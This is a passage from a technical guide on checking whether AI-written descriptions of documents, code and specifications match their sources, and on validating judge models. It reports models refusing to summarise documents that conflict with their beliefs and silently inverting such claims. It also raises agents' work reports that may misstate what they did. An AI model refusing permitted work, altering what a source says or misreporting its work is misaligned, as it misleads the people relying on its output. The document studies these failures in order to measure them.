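| GraphRAG | Material found with the help of a map of related people, things and ideas | 54% |
| Long context | The source text, placed directly in the prompt | 53% |

With 240 claims, a gap of five or six points could easily be due to chance, so the results do not show that either alternative beats an ordinary search.

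When the researchers reduced the six categories to two, accuracy rose to 75–80%. Part of the rise comes from guessing, because a random guess is correct 17% of the time with six categories and 50% of the time with two. The formula for kappa can correct for this if the probability of a correct guess replaces chance agreement. The corrected scores are 0.38 to 0.45 with six categories and 0.50 to 0.60 with two, which is a smaller difference than in the raw accuracy.

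The rest of the gap comes from distinctions that a judge doesn't have to make when there are only two categories. One claim was that several signs of stress among teachers had all increased by a statistically significant amount. An expert marked it partly true because the increase in "difficulty coping" was not significant, but GraphRAG marked it true. Splitting the claim into one statement per sign of stress would have removed the need for the "partly true" category and made the error easier to find.

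Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that fifteen models similarly performed poorly at predicting which of six ratings the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had given to each of more than 6,000 claims. That test concerned whether claims about the world were true, rather than whether descriptions matched a technical artefact.

In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) found much closer agreement with experts when they used GPT-5.2 to judge plain-language summaries of medical research. Another model split each summary into single claims, and the judge then labelled each claim as totally, partially or not supported. The judge used the abstract to check claims that restated the research, and other medical papers to check explanations that the summary had added.

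The judge matched the majority of three medical annotators on 90.9% of 77 claims. Pairs of annotators agreed on 86% to 90% of the claims, so the judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. When the same judge decided whether whole summaries introduced or reinforced biased framing of protected groups, it matched the majority of four annotators on only 60% of the summaries.

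The difference is probably mainly because a single claim can be compared with a passage, while no passage settles whether a whole summary has a biased framing. The experts found framing hard to judge too, and pairs of them agreed on 40% to 100% of the summaries. When experts disagree that much, the majority label is uncertain, and even a good judge can't match it reliably. The wide range also suggests that they reviewed few summaries, so the 60% figure is rough.

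The same reasoning helps explain why RAND's scores were much lower than the 90.9% for medical claims. RAND's systems had to handle longer sources, more categories, and claims that could combine several facts. RAND also relied on individual experts' ratings and did not measure how often they agreed, so it is unclear how high a score was possible.

### Showing the judge labelled examples

Examples can convey distinctions that are hard to put into instructions. In FaithJudge, the judge's prompt includes up to nine labelled summaries of the same article. The labels link each error to the relevant part of the source and give its seriousness. The table shows each judge's balanced accuracy on FaithBench with the best of the three prompts described earlier, which contain no examples, and its accuracy in FaithJudge.

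| Judge | Best without examples | With examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9 | 71.9 | +14.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 | 60.8 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6 | 77.5 | +10.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.3 | 73.2 | +8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 79.5 | +13.6 |
| o3-mini | 68.8 | 84.0 | +15.2 |

Adding examples made the judge catch more hallucinations but also raise slightly more false alarms. With o3-mini, the gain was smaller on three other sets of labelled responses (4 to 10 points) than on FaithBench, whose deliberately hard cases left more room for improvement.

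An example from Tamber and colleagues shows both the benefit and the risk. Grok-3 summarised an article that described a chemical as "reportedly carcinogenic", but the summary left out "reportedly". FaithJudge flagged this change in certainty. It also flagged the statement that the factory "was relocated", because according to the article the plant had originally been planned for another city. This second objection is debatable, because the article also says that the local government decided to "relocate the factory".

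The labelled examples must not include the description under test, or the judge could simply copy the label.

### Validating a judge

An accuracy figure from one kind of artefact may not hold for another. *ProofPatch* (2026) tested a judge on whether formal mathematical statements matched their informal versions. On one collection, 90.5% of its flags were correct. On graduate-level statements, it flagged 78 of 143 and was right about only 40 of them, or 51.3%. An evaluator therefore has to test the judge on the kind of artefact it will check:

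1. Label a random sample of real descriptions, and set part of it aside. Use the rest to write the prompt and choose examples.
2. Plant errors of the types that are rare in the sample, and report those results separately.
3. Run the judge on the material set aside, without showing it the labels. The human labellers should not see the judge's verdicts either, a rule that Zhang and colleagues followed when they checked their judge models.
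4. Repeat the run with the same prompt and again with a reworded one, and count how many verdicts change.
5. Report both kinds of mistake: the share of real errors that the judge missed and the share of faithful claims that it flagged.

Suppose the material set aside contains 200 claims:

| | Judge flags the claim | Judge passes the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real error | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Faithful claim | 8 | 152 | 160 |

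The judge misses 20% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the faithful claims. Its overall accuracy is 92%, a figure that doesn't show how many errors it misses. With only 40 errors in the sample, the judge's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. An evaluator who needs a more precise figure has to label more errors. Correcting an error rate for the judge's mistakes is a separate step.

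The evaluator should repeat the test whenever either model changes. A new describing model may make errors that the judge is worse at catching, or may belong to the judge's family. A new judge may behave differently from the old one even if their names are similar. In the tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, rewording lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's agreement by 1.6 points on facts and 6.2 on coherence, but lowered another Gemini Flash model's agreement by 10.0 and 29.8 points.

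Newer judges can still be inconsistent. Kimi K3 gave the same coherence rating to an identical prompt 90% of the time, but GLM-5.2 did so only 67% of the time. A judge can also be consistently wrong, so these figures can help an evaluator choose which judges to test but can't replace testing them against human labels.

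## Checking descriptions of code

Unlike a prose document, a piece of code may depend on other files for much of what it does, so a checker that reads only that piece can't judge every claim about it. A checker can also test some claims by running the code.

Suppose a control program contains this function, a named piece of code that other parts of the program can use:

```
def check_valve(pressure, mode):
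    if over_limit(pressure) and mode != "maintenance":
        close_valve()
```

A model describes `check_valve` as "closes the valve when pressure exceeds 8 bar, except in maintenance mode". The exception is visible in that function's code, but the 8 bar limit is inside another function, `over_limit`, which may be in another file. A checker can read the limit there, or run `check_valve` on a simulated valve at 7.9 and 8.1 bar and see whether the valve closes at each pressure.

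### Reading the code with its dependencies

In *ReFEree*, Bae, Na and colleagues (2026) built a judge that reads a function along with its *dependencies*, the other code that the function relies on. To decide which errors the judge should look for, they had three models each summarise 100 Python and Java functions, and three people marked the errors in the 300 summaries. They kept the 384 errors that at least two people had marked.

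| Type of error | Share | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 14% | The summary refers to a function as `should_exclude`, but its name is `should_remove` |
| Type | 15% | The result is supposedly the name of a package, but the function returns the package itself |
| Functionality | 35% | A function joins several lookup tables, and the summary adds that it also flattens tables nested inside them |
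| Irrelevant context | 33% | A summary of a date function explains what Coordinated Universal Time is |

The other 3% were mostly repetitions. "Irrelevant context" covers both true but unnecessary background and unsupported claims about what a function is for. None of the types covers omissions, because Bae and colleagues chose not to measure completeness.

ReFEree scores a summary in five steps:

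1. A program maps the whole project, recording which functions, classes and variables depend on which others.
2. Starting from the function in question, it goes one step outwards and collects what it finds there. For software from outside the project, it takes the entry in the published documentation.
3. It splits the summary into sentences.
4. A judge model reads the function and the collected material, and decides whether each sentence contains each of the four types of error.
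5. The score is the share of these checks that found no error.

For a summary with n sentences, the formula is:

score = (1 / 4n) × Σ f(s, c)

The sum runs over every sentence s and every error type c, and f(s, c) is 1 if the judge finds no error of that type in that sentence and 0 if it finds one. A five-sentence summary with one wrong function name scores 19/20, or 0.95. Because the score is an average, it can be high even when the summary contains a serious error.

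Bae and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 2,055 summaries on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average of three correlation measures, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge in every row except the first.

| Method | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 0.037 | 0.172 |
| One rating for the whole summary, function only | 0.400 | 0.406 |
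| One rating for the whole summary, with dependencies | 0.418 | 0.463 |
| ReFEree, function only | 0.404 | 0.438 |
| ReFEree, with dependencies | 0.459 | 0.480 |

Adding dependencies helped both kinds of judge. For Java, it closed most of the gap between the simpler judge and ReFEree. Including dependencies up to two steps away instead of one lowered ReFEree's Python result to 0.448, probably because the additional code was mostly irrelevant to the summary.

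These correlations look low for a judge that got about 93% of its individual checks right. One likely reason is that the human raters considered how badly each error would mislead a reader, while the formula weights all errors equally.

The main weakness of the test is that its errors were planted. ChatGPT wrote the summaries from a prompt that required at least one false sentence and listed the same four types of error that ReFEree looks for. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well ReFEree would find other kinds of error or perform on ordinary summaries, where most sentences may be right.

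ReFEree also became less reliable for functions with more dependencies. It got 2.6% of its functionality checks wrong for functions with none, but 10.6% for functions with more than ten. For classes and outside software, the judge reads documentation instead of code, so it could accept a summary that repeats a mistake in that documentation.

### Turning a description into tests

A *unit test* is a short program that runs a function on a chosen input and checks the result. In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) used unit tests to check comments that models had written about Java code. They first read 540 comments themselves and found inaccurate statements in about a fifth of GPT-4's comments and a third of GPT-3.5's.

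They then had GPT-3.5 write tests from its own comments. They gave it the comment, the function's name and inputs, and some examples of how to use the code. They left out the body of the function because the model might otherwise have written tests that matched the code instead of the comment. According to one comment, a function returns an empty value, `null`, when it doesn't recognise a column name. When the test used an unknown column name, the function raised an error instead. A failed test like this shows the reviewer which claim is wrong.

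But many tests fail because the test itself is wrong. At one cut-off, the method would have removed 46% of the comments that misdescribed the code's behaviour, but also 28% of the accurate ones. Accurate comments were about twice as common, so more than half of the removed comments would have been accurate.

### A second version of the code

*CASCADE* reduces these false alarms by checking the tests themselves. It was designed for human-written documentation but works the same way for a model's description.

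Its main example is `startsWithAny`, a function in a widely used Java library that checks whether a text begins with any of several strings. According to the documentation, the check ignores capitalization, but the code is case-sensitive. The mismatch is hard to see because the comparison happens several function calls below `startsWithAny`. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1-mini directly whether there was an inconsistency, it usually answered no.

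CASCADE checks the function like this:

1. A model lists the behaviours in the documentation, each in the form "if this condition holds, then this happens".
2. The model writes a test for each behaviour. One test requires the answer "true" for the text "HELLO World!" and the string "hell".
3. CASCADE runs the tests on the existing code. This test fails, because the code treats "HELL" and "hell" as different.
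4. The model writes a new version of the function from the same documentation, without seeing the old version.
5. CASCADE runs the same tests on the new version. This time the test passes, because the new code ignores capitals.

Each test has one of four outcomes:

| Old code | New code | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | "Hello" does not start with "a" | No mismatch on this point |
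| Fail | Fail | The test wrongly requires a text to start with every string in the list | The test is probably wrong |
| Fail | Pass | "HELLO World!" starts with "hell" | The old code and the documentation disagree |
| Pass | Fail | "Hello" does not start with "a", but the new code always answers "true" | The new code is probably wrong |

CASCADE flags a function only if at least one test fails on the old code and passes on the new code. It does not flag the function if any test passes on the old code and fails on the new code, because the new code is then too unreliable to use as evidence.

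This rule discards a lot of evidence. CASCADE wrote an average of 8.4 tests per function. About 2.0 of them failed on both the old and new code, and only 0.4 failed on the old code and passed on the new. Most of the discarded tests were probably wrong, but some may have exposed a real mismatch in an unusual case that the new code also handled badly.

The second version doesn't remove every false alarm either. The same model writes the tests and the new code, so it can misread an unclear sentence in the same way both times. The false alarms examined on the balanced test set came from such shared mistakes.

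### How much CASCADE finds

The test set contains the 71 mismatches described earlier, which developers had found and corrected, and 814 pairs of code and documentation treated as consistent. Of these pairs, 71 are the corrected versions of the mismatches. The other 743 come from the same classes, and the researchers assumed they were consistent because the developers left them unchanged when correcting the mismatches. Some of the 743 may contain mismatches that nobody noticed, so some of CASCADE's apparent false alarms may be correct detections.

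The table compares CASCADE with direct questions to the same model, GPT-4.1-mini. The balanced set has 71 pairs of each kind.

| Method | Precision, balanced set | Precision, 10% mismatched | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are the code and documentation consistent?" | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| "Is there an inconsistency?" | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| CASCADE's tests, without the new code | 0.60 | – | 0.59 |
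| Full CASCADE | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.21 |

On the balanced set, the tests alone found 41 mismatches and raised 27 false alarms. The full method found 15 and raised two, so the extra checks removed 25 false alarms but also discarded 26 real mismatches. Having fewer false alarms may suit developers, who tend to abandon a tool that wastes their time, but the full method misses about four fifths of the mismatches. Even CASCADE's precision fell to 0.39 when mismatches were rarer, for reasons a later section explains.

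GPT-4.1-mini was a small model even when it was new. Most of the mismatches that CASCADE missed involved tests that would not compile or didn't cover the mismatch. Current models should make fewer such mistakes, but they should also be better at spotting mismatches by reading. The results therefore don't show how large CASCADE's advantage would be today.

The researchers also ran versions of CASCADE, mostly with the older GPT-4o-mini, on open-source projects in Java, C# and Rust. In the nine projects with detailed results, CASCADE checked 7,756 functions and raised 74 alarms, of which 30 were real. The researchers considered 17 of those too minor to report. They reported the other 13, all previously unknown, and 10 have since been fixed.

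In one case the code was at fault. According to the documentation, a C# function returned a random number between any two limits, but it crashed when the lower limit was close to the largest number the computer could store. CASCADE can show that code and documentation disagree, but not which is wrong. That doesn't matter when checking a model's description, because the description should match the code as it is, including any mistakes.

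CASCADE's error rates may not apply to descriptions written by models. The mistake in `startsWithAny` probably arose when someone copied documentation from a similar function, and other documentation goes out of date when developers change the code. A model that has just read the current code will make different mistakes. The study by Kang and colleagues is closer to that situation, but it covers only behaviour in Java functions, and the models it tested are now old.

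### Rebuilding code to find omissions

Tests based on a description can expose a false claim, but they rarely expose something the description leaves out. An evaluator can look for omissions by having a model rebuild the code from the description alone, then running the original program's tests on the new code. If the new code fails, the description may lack something that the original code needed.

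*Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) scores a description by the share of the original tests passed by code rebuilt from it. Failures often had simple causes, such as the description omitting the exact wording of an output message, a software library the code needed, or a rule like "this value must never change". *SONAR* (2026) also uses rebuilt code as evidence when scoring a summary, so no one has to write a reference summary.

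A description may pass even if it is incomplete, because a model may guess the missing behaviour from a function's name. It may also fail for omitting details that a reader doesn't need. For example, someone deciding whether to use a function may not need the exact wording of its error messages. A description that only copied the code would do very well, so *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* also compares the length of each description with that of the code.

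### Reading without running

A judge that only reads code can raise so many alarms that nobody would use it. *DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,991 functions with human-written documentation from 20 popular projects in four programming languages. With ordinary prompts, Llama 3.1 70B flagged over 90% of the functions, often because the documentation left out some detail of the code. Telling the model to ignore such omissions barely helped.

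DocPrism instead asks the model about three kinds of mismatch separately:

- *Over-promise*: the documentation describes something that the code doesn't do.
- *Direct mismatch*: the code does something different from what the documentation describes.
- *Under-promise*: the code does something that the documentation doesn't mention.

An ordinary program then deletes every under-promise from the answer. This reduced the share of functions flagged to 17%, and 63% of those had a real mismatch. Xu and colleagues didn't measure recall on this set, because they checked only the functions DocPrism flagged. Recall was 0.71 on a separate set of 52 functions, but only a handful of those had a mismatch.

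Deleting under-promises, where the description says less than the code does, makes sense for documentation because it should be shorter than the code. But this also deletes important omissions, so omissions need a separate check against a list of facts.

About 35% of DocPrism's false alarms occurred because the model wasn't given the functions that the code called. For example, one function's documentation said that it prints "bug information". The function got that information from `info()`, and the model flagged a mismatch because it didn't have the code for `info()`. Supplying the dependencies, as ReFEree does, might prevent many of these errors. Another 48% of the false alarms came from faulty reasoning about code or documentation that the model was given.

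Xu and colleagues also show that artificial test data can be misleading. C4RLLaMA, a model trained to detect these mismatches, had a precision of 0.83 on a standard test set whose mismatches were made by pairing old documentation with newer code. When run on 500 real Java functions, it flagged all of them, and its precision in a labelled sample was 0.08. DocPrism's precision fell much less, from 0.78 to 0.58.

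### Comments on code changes

Models also write review comments, which point out possible problems in a proposed code change. These comments often contain claims about the code, which can be false. In one example from *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a change only made a program fetch a user's details in the background. The comment warned that the change exposed the database to attack, although it contained no database query.

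One study tested automated judges on 143 comments that three models had written about code at the software company Atlassian. People had labelled 32 of the comments (22%) as hallucinated. The best judge was Gemini 3, prompted to look for evidence for and against each comment before deciding whether it was hallucinated. It had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.85. A simpler prompt scored 0.82 and cost about $0.009 per comment.

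The 0.85 is probably less impressive than it looks. The judge's recall is also given as 0.85, but catching 27 of the 32 hallucinated comments would give 0.84, and catching 28 would give 0.88. The scores are probably averages over hallucinated and sound comments, weighted by how common each is. On that measure, a judge that never flagged anything would have a recall of 0.78.

Developers' reactions only weakly support the judges' verdicts. Developers gave a thumbs-up to 67% to 72% of the comments that the judges passed, depending on the model and prompt, and to about 66% of all the comments with a reaction. Comments that the judges passed were therefore only slightly more likely to get a thumbs-up. Developers may also dislike an accurate comment because it is trivial.

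Running code can validate some review comments, though many can't be checked this way. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues argue that it can't validate review comments, but one of their own examples recommends calling `isPresent()` on a piece of text. Java doesn't allow this, so the program would no longer compile if someone followed the suggestion.

### What reading and running can each settle

Whether to read the code or run it depends on the claim.

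| Claim | Reading the code | Running the code |
|---|---|---|
| Capital letters make no difference | May miss a comparison several calls deep | One test can disprove it |
| The function never returns an empty value | Can sometimes prove it, if the code is short | Can disprove it but rarely prove it |
| The valve closes within 200 ms | Usually can't establish the time | Needs measurements on the real equipment |
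| The function is meant for web crawlers | Needs a comment or design document that states the purpose | Can't establish the purpose |
| The program stores results because the database is slow | Needs a record of the reason | Can show that it stores results, but not why |

Running the code is most useful for checking claims about what happens for a given input, because the computer follows every call without anyone having to find the right file. It can also reveal problems that are easy to miss when reading the code, such as the rounding error that crashed the C# function.

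Many false or unsupported claims about code aren't about its behaviour. A third of the errors in ReFEree's original 300 summaries were irrelevant context, including invented purposes and uses, and few tests would catch those. Some purposes can't be checked by reading the code either. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a model wrote that a function accepted any compression method on a list. The developers' own comment limited it to four methods, but neither the function nor its class showed that limit.

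Running code also takes preparation. CASCADE found 107 documented mismatches but could use only 71, because the rest were in old projects that wouldn't run. A judge that only reads the code can still examine such projects.

A sensible way to check a model's description is to split it into claims and test the ones about behaviour, writing each test without looking at the function's body. If a test fails, a person should check that the test matches the claim before labelling the claim contradicted. If every test passes, the claim still needs support from the code, because the tests may have missed a case where it is false. A judge or a person can check the remaining claims by reading the function, its direct dependencies and any design documents that count as part of the artefact. Even a correct description may be a guess from the function's name. An evaluator can detect this by altering the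 code, as the next section explains.

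## Changing the artefact to see whether the description follows

An evaluator can test whether a description comes from the artefact or from a guess based on something like a function's name by changing only one part of the artefact and asking for a new description in a fresh session. If the model used the changed part, the new description should reflect the change. If it instead described what such artefacts usually contain, the description will stay the same and may now be false.

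Suppose a specification requires a shut-off valve to *close* within 200 ms when pressure exceeds 8 bar, and the evaluator changes "close" to "open". The new description could turn out in several ways:

| New description | Result |
|---|---|
| The valve must open within 200 ms above 8 bar | Followed the change |
| The valve must close within 200 ms above 8 bar | False, and probably based on what shut-off valves usually do |
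| The valve must respond within 200 ms above 8 bar | Too general to show the change |
| The valve must open within 200 ms above 8 bar. (Shut-off valves normally close, so this may be a mistake.) | Followed the change and flagged it |
| I can't describe this requirement because it looks wrong | Refused |

Changing the artefact tests the model that writes the descriptions, unlike planting errors in descriptions, which tests a checker. The evaluator needs to examine only the claim about the changed part, because the rest of the artefact stayed the same. A pass therefore shows only that the model used that part. For example, if the changed part is a 200 ms limit, the description could state the limit correctly and still invent a reason for it.

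### Mutated programs

*Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to Python programs. It uses *mutations*, a term from software testing for small deliberate changes that make a program behave differently. A statement mutation removes, repeats or moves a line. A value mutation changes a constant or an input, and a decision mutation changes an arithmetic or logical operator, for example from "equal" to "not equal".

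The model summarised the original program and the mutated one in separate sessions, with the same short prompt. People then compared the two summaries. The model passed if they could identify the change from the summaries alone.

One program stored numbers in a *heap*, a list arranged so that the smallest number comes first. It contained this function:

```
def get_min(self):
    if not self.heap:
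        return None
    return self.heap[0]
```

The mutation replaced `self.heap[0]`, the first item, with `self.heap[-1]`, the last item. For the heap [2, 5, 3, 9], the original function returns 2 and the mutated one returns 9. GPT-4 described both as returning "the smallest element in the heap", which is false for the mutated function. The unchanged name `get_min` may have misled the model. A text label had a similar effect in another program, which printed customers' wallet balances after the word "Wallet". When a mutation made it print the contents of their shopping carts instead, GPT-4 still described the output as wallet balances.

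The study made 624 such comparisons on 62 programs. GPT-4 summarised 324 mutated versions of 12 programs that it had largely written. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 then each summarised 150 mutated versions of 50 human-written programs, most of them short single functions.

On the 12 programs, GPT-4 passed 76.5% of the tests for single functions, 33.3% for single classes (functions grouped with the data they share), 28.4% for programs with several classes, and 17.3% for multi-threaded programs, which run several parts at the same time. The table gives the results for the human-written programs.

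| Mutation | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 46.0% | 76.0% |
| Decision | 44.0% | 88.0% |
| Value | 58.0% | 92.0% |
| All | 49.3% | 85.3% |

A failure can mean that the summary was false, as with `get_min`, or that it was too general to show the change, so these pass rates aren't accuracy rates. For example, one mutation stopped a function from returning a result, but neither summary had mentioned the result. Khatib and colleagues describe both kinds of failure without counting them. A summary that was too general to pass may still be good, since the prompt didn't ask for any particular level of detail.

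The fall from 76.5% to 17.3% is therefore hard to interpret. The median program was 60 lines long when GPT-4 passed and 116 when it failed. Summaries of longer programs usually leave out more, so many of the extra failures may be general summaries rather than false ones. There were also only three programs of each structure, so one unusual program could have changed a figure considerably.

GPT-4 did much worse on the human-written programs (49.3%) than on the single functions it had largely written itself (76.5%). Both sets consisted mainly of single functions, so structure doesn't explain the gap. The human-written problems were deliberately difficult, and a model's own code may be easier for it to describe. The lower figure is probably a better guide to how GPT-4 handled unfamiliar code.

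GPT-5.2 missed only 22 of the 150 changes, and the models that have since replaced it probably miss fewer. But in more than 48% of the cases it passed, its description also marked the code as wrong, with words such as "bug" or "should be". Many of the mutations broke well-known algorithms, so the model could pass by detecting a departure from the usual version. Changing one reasonable behaviour to another, such as ascending order to descending order, would remove that clue.

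### Documents that conflict with a model's beliefs

The 940 document pairs that Zahraei and colleagues wrote, a collection called FaithConflict, apply the same method to claims about the world. Each document presents its claim as the conclusion of a large international study. In one pair, the Earth orbits the Sun in one document and the Sun orbits the Earth in the other. The main measure is the FaithGap:

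FaithGap = faithful share for agreeing documents − faithful share for conflicting documents

Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap was 32.3 percentage points, and a model that reported every claim as written would have a gap of zero.

A judge model sorted each summary into one of eight categories. The examples here are invented.

| Category | Example | Counted as faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. | Yes |
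| Separate disclaimer | The study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. [Note: this contradicts astronomy.] | Yes |
| Hedging | The study alleges that the Sun orbits the Earth. | No |
| Editorial label | The study falsely stated that the Sun orbits the Earth. | No |
| Appended correction | The study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. However, the Earth orbits the Sun. | No |
| Reframing | This appears to be a parody of a study. | No |
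| Refusal | I can't summarise this document. | No |
| Silent inversion | The study confirmed that the Earth orbits the Sun. | No |

The 22 model versions came from the open families Llama 3.1, Tulu-3, OLMo-3, Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse, plus Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The average gap was 30.7 points for "safety" documents, which covered health and science misinformation and social prejudice. It was 16.8 points for plain facts and mathematics, and about zero for contested questions such as immigration policy, on which the models had no firm belief.

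Zahraei and colleagues could track the gap through training for four of the models. Developers first train a model to imitate example answers, then train it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Last, they reward it for answers that a program can verify.

| Model | Gap after imitation | Gap after preference training | Gap in the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
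| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

Preference training also made the failures harder to notice. For safety documents that conflicted with Tulu-3 70B's beliefs, the model's silent inversion rate rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while its hedging rate rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

### Testing the explanations

Zahraei and colleagues argue that safety training is a primary cause of the gap on safety documents. To test this, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without safety examples. Leaving out those examples reduced the gap on safety documents from 40.4 to 32.9 points, but the gap on facts and mathematics grew from 20.8 to 25.0. The overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2, so safety examples account for a small part of it.

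The researchers also propose that preference training penalises faithful summaries of false sources. They tested this by comparing faithful and unfaithful responses using Tulu-3's reward model, which scores answers according to learned preferences. It scored the faithful response higher in 78.6% of the safety pairs and 97.4% of the pairs on contested questions, which is evidence against a general penalty. But it did so in only 23.1% of the pairs involving plain factual errors, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth. This exception matters most to a technical reviewer, because a summary should preserve plain errors in its source. However, the researchers built these responses from templates, and a comparison of real model outputs on safety documents showed no clear preference.

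The researchers repeated preference training for Tulu-3 8B with pairs that favoured faithful summaries, and the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. This is the best evidence that preference training matters. They did not measure whether the change made the model less safe or less capable.

Asking models to reason before summarising widened the gap for 17 of the 22 versions. For Llama 3.1 70B, it grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points. Claude's gap barely changed, but only because its faithfulness fell by about the same amount on both kinds of document, from 99.0% to 42.4% when the claim agreed with its beliefs and from 66.7% to 10.3% when the claim conflicted with them. Claude's reasoning often included arguments that the source was misinformation or a fabrication, which was partly correct, since the researchers had made the documents up.

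Reasoning had the opposite effect on real texts. When seven models reasoned before summarising 328 social media posts containing health misinformation, all of them became more faithful, and the average share of unfaithful summaries fell from 40.9% to 30.5%. Reasoning may therefore reduce faithfulness only on documents that look artificial.

### Newer models and ordinary facts

No FaithConflict results appear to exist for the current leading models. Zahraei and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in a follow-up with other output formats, but got no usable answers. Two other studies from 2026 tested some newer models on more ordinary facts and found much smaller effects.

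*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* reports that nine open models, including Qwen3.5 122B and Gemma 4 31B, were almost as faithful to false data as to true data. The models turned short database entries about Czech and Slovak topics into sentences. False entries lowered the average faithfulness score by 0.049 on a scale from 1 to 5. The topics were obscure, and even the best model correctly classified entries as true, false or fictional only 54% of the time, so the models often had no belief that the data could contradict. But for entries that the two largest models classified as false, their average score was only 0.02 lower than for entries they classified as true. All nine models ran with little or no reasoning.

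The choice of judge mattered more than whether the data were true. The scores above came from Kimi K3. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which agreed less well with human scorers, the drop for the same sentences was 0.177. Kimi K3 also scored higher than people did, by 0.35 points for true data and 0.16 for false data. The 0.19 difference between these two gaps is several times larger than the effect Kimi K3 was used to measure.

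In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed five models a sentence containing a wrong answer before asking each of 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the wrong answer 99.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 98.4%. The same Claude model followed FaithConflict's conflicting documents far less often, so the result depends heavily on the subject and the task. When the models had answered the question before seeing the sentence, the two rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and models repeated the wrong answer less often on well-known subjects. It is therefore safer to request a description in a fresh session, before the model has said anything about the subject.

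The kind of description may matter too. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts with a model's knowledge had little effect on tasks that needed little of that knowledge, but substantially hurt performance on tasks that needed a lot. By that reasoning, a model should be less likely to make mistakes when listing a specification's requirements than when explaining why they make sense.

### When a flag or a refusal is a fault

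FaithConflict counts refusals as unfaithful. If they counted as acceptable, Claude's gap would shrink from 32.3 to about 13 points. Claude refused to summarise 19.4% of the conflicting documents, and for 23.4% of those on facts and mathematics, it reported the claim and then corrected it. These refusals and corrections make up about three quarters of its failures. After preference training, Tulu-3 70B had a gap close to Claude's 32.3 points, but about 70% of its failures were silent inversions, which, unlike refusals, give the reader no reason to open the source.

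The evaluator should leave refusals out of the rate of false descriptions but report them separately, because a refusal is still a failure to do the job.

A description can flag a suspected mistake as long as it also reports what the artefact contains. After one mutation, GPT-4 wrote that a sorting function split its list using a third of the length, and that this should have been half. The summary would have been at fault if it had reported only a split in half.

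Some of FaithConflict's categories are too strict for technical descriptions. A description counts as unfaithful if it appends a correction but faithful if it adds a separate disclaimer, although both can report the claim unchanged. The scoring rules also treat "according to the document" as hedging. In a description of a specification, that phrase only names the source, whereas "purportedly" casts doubt on it.

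Prompts that forbid comment can make a model less faithful. Telling models to report only what the document stated, without judgement, raised GPT-4o's faithfulness to conflicting documents from 78.6% to 96.1% and Claude's from 66.7% to 75.5%. But Gemma 3 12B's fell from 86.7% to 80.1%, mainly because it could no longer report a claim and add a disclaimer. A better prompt would ask the model to report the artefact's content unchanged and let it note any doubts separately.

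### Choosing the changes

A good change is one that a competent reader would have to mention. The evaluator can find such changes like this:

1. Get a description of the original artefact and pick a specific claim that its readers need. The model has already shown that it considers this detail worth including, so it should normally include the new version too.
2. Change the part of the artefact behind that claim, moving it away from what a model would guess. Changing "close" to "open" for a shut-off valve is a strong test. Changing 8 bar to 6 bar is a weak one, because a model that never saw the original has little reason to guess 8.
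3. Keep most of the changes believable, so that the model can't pass just by spotting an obvious mistake.
4. Confirm that the change matters. For code, find an input for which the two versions give different results. For a specification, ask an engineer whether they would build something different.
5. Update every other mention of the detail, including names, comments and tables, or the artefact will contradict itself. Leaving a misleading name in place is a useful test too, but its results belong in a separate group.
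6. Request several descriptions of each version, all in fresh sessions with the same prompt. The descriptions of the original show how often the model drops the detail even when nothing has changed.
7. Label each new description as following the change, false, too general or a refusal, and note any flags.

A person should do the labelling where possible. According to *Task Matters*, a judge model's own knowledge can bias its verdicts, so a judge that also expects shut-off valves to close might accept the same false description.

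## Checking agents' reports of their own work

When an AI agent finishes a coding job, it usually writes a *work report*, an account of what it did and what it established. Developers often read the report instead of the code, and another agent may rely on it to continue the job. Suppose an agent has fixed the valve's control program and reports:

> I changed the time limit to 200 ms and ran the full test suite. All 48 tests pass, and the fix is on pull request 31.

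| Claim | Where to check it |
|---|---|
| The time limit is now 200 ms | The changed code |
| The agent ran the full test suite | The list of commands it ran |
| All 48 tests pass | The output of a test run after the last edit |
| The fix is on pull request 31 | The place the agent sent the code to, and the place pull request 31 takes its code from |

A reviewer who has just the final code can check only the first claim. The artefact for a work report is therefore the code change together with an ordered record of the agent's commands, their output and its edits.

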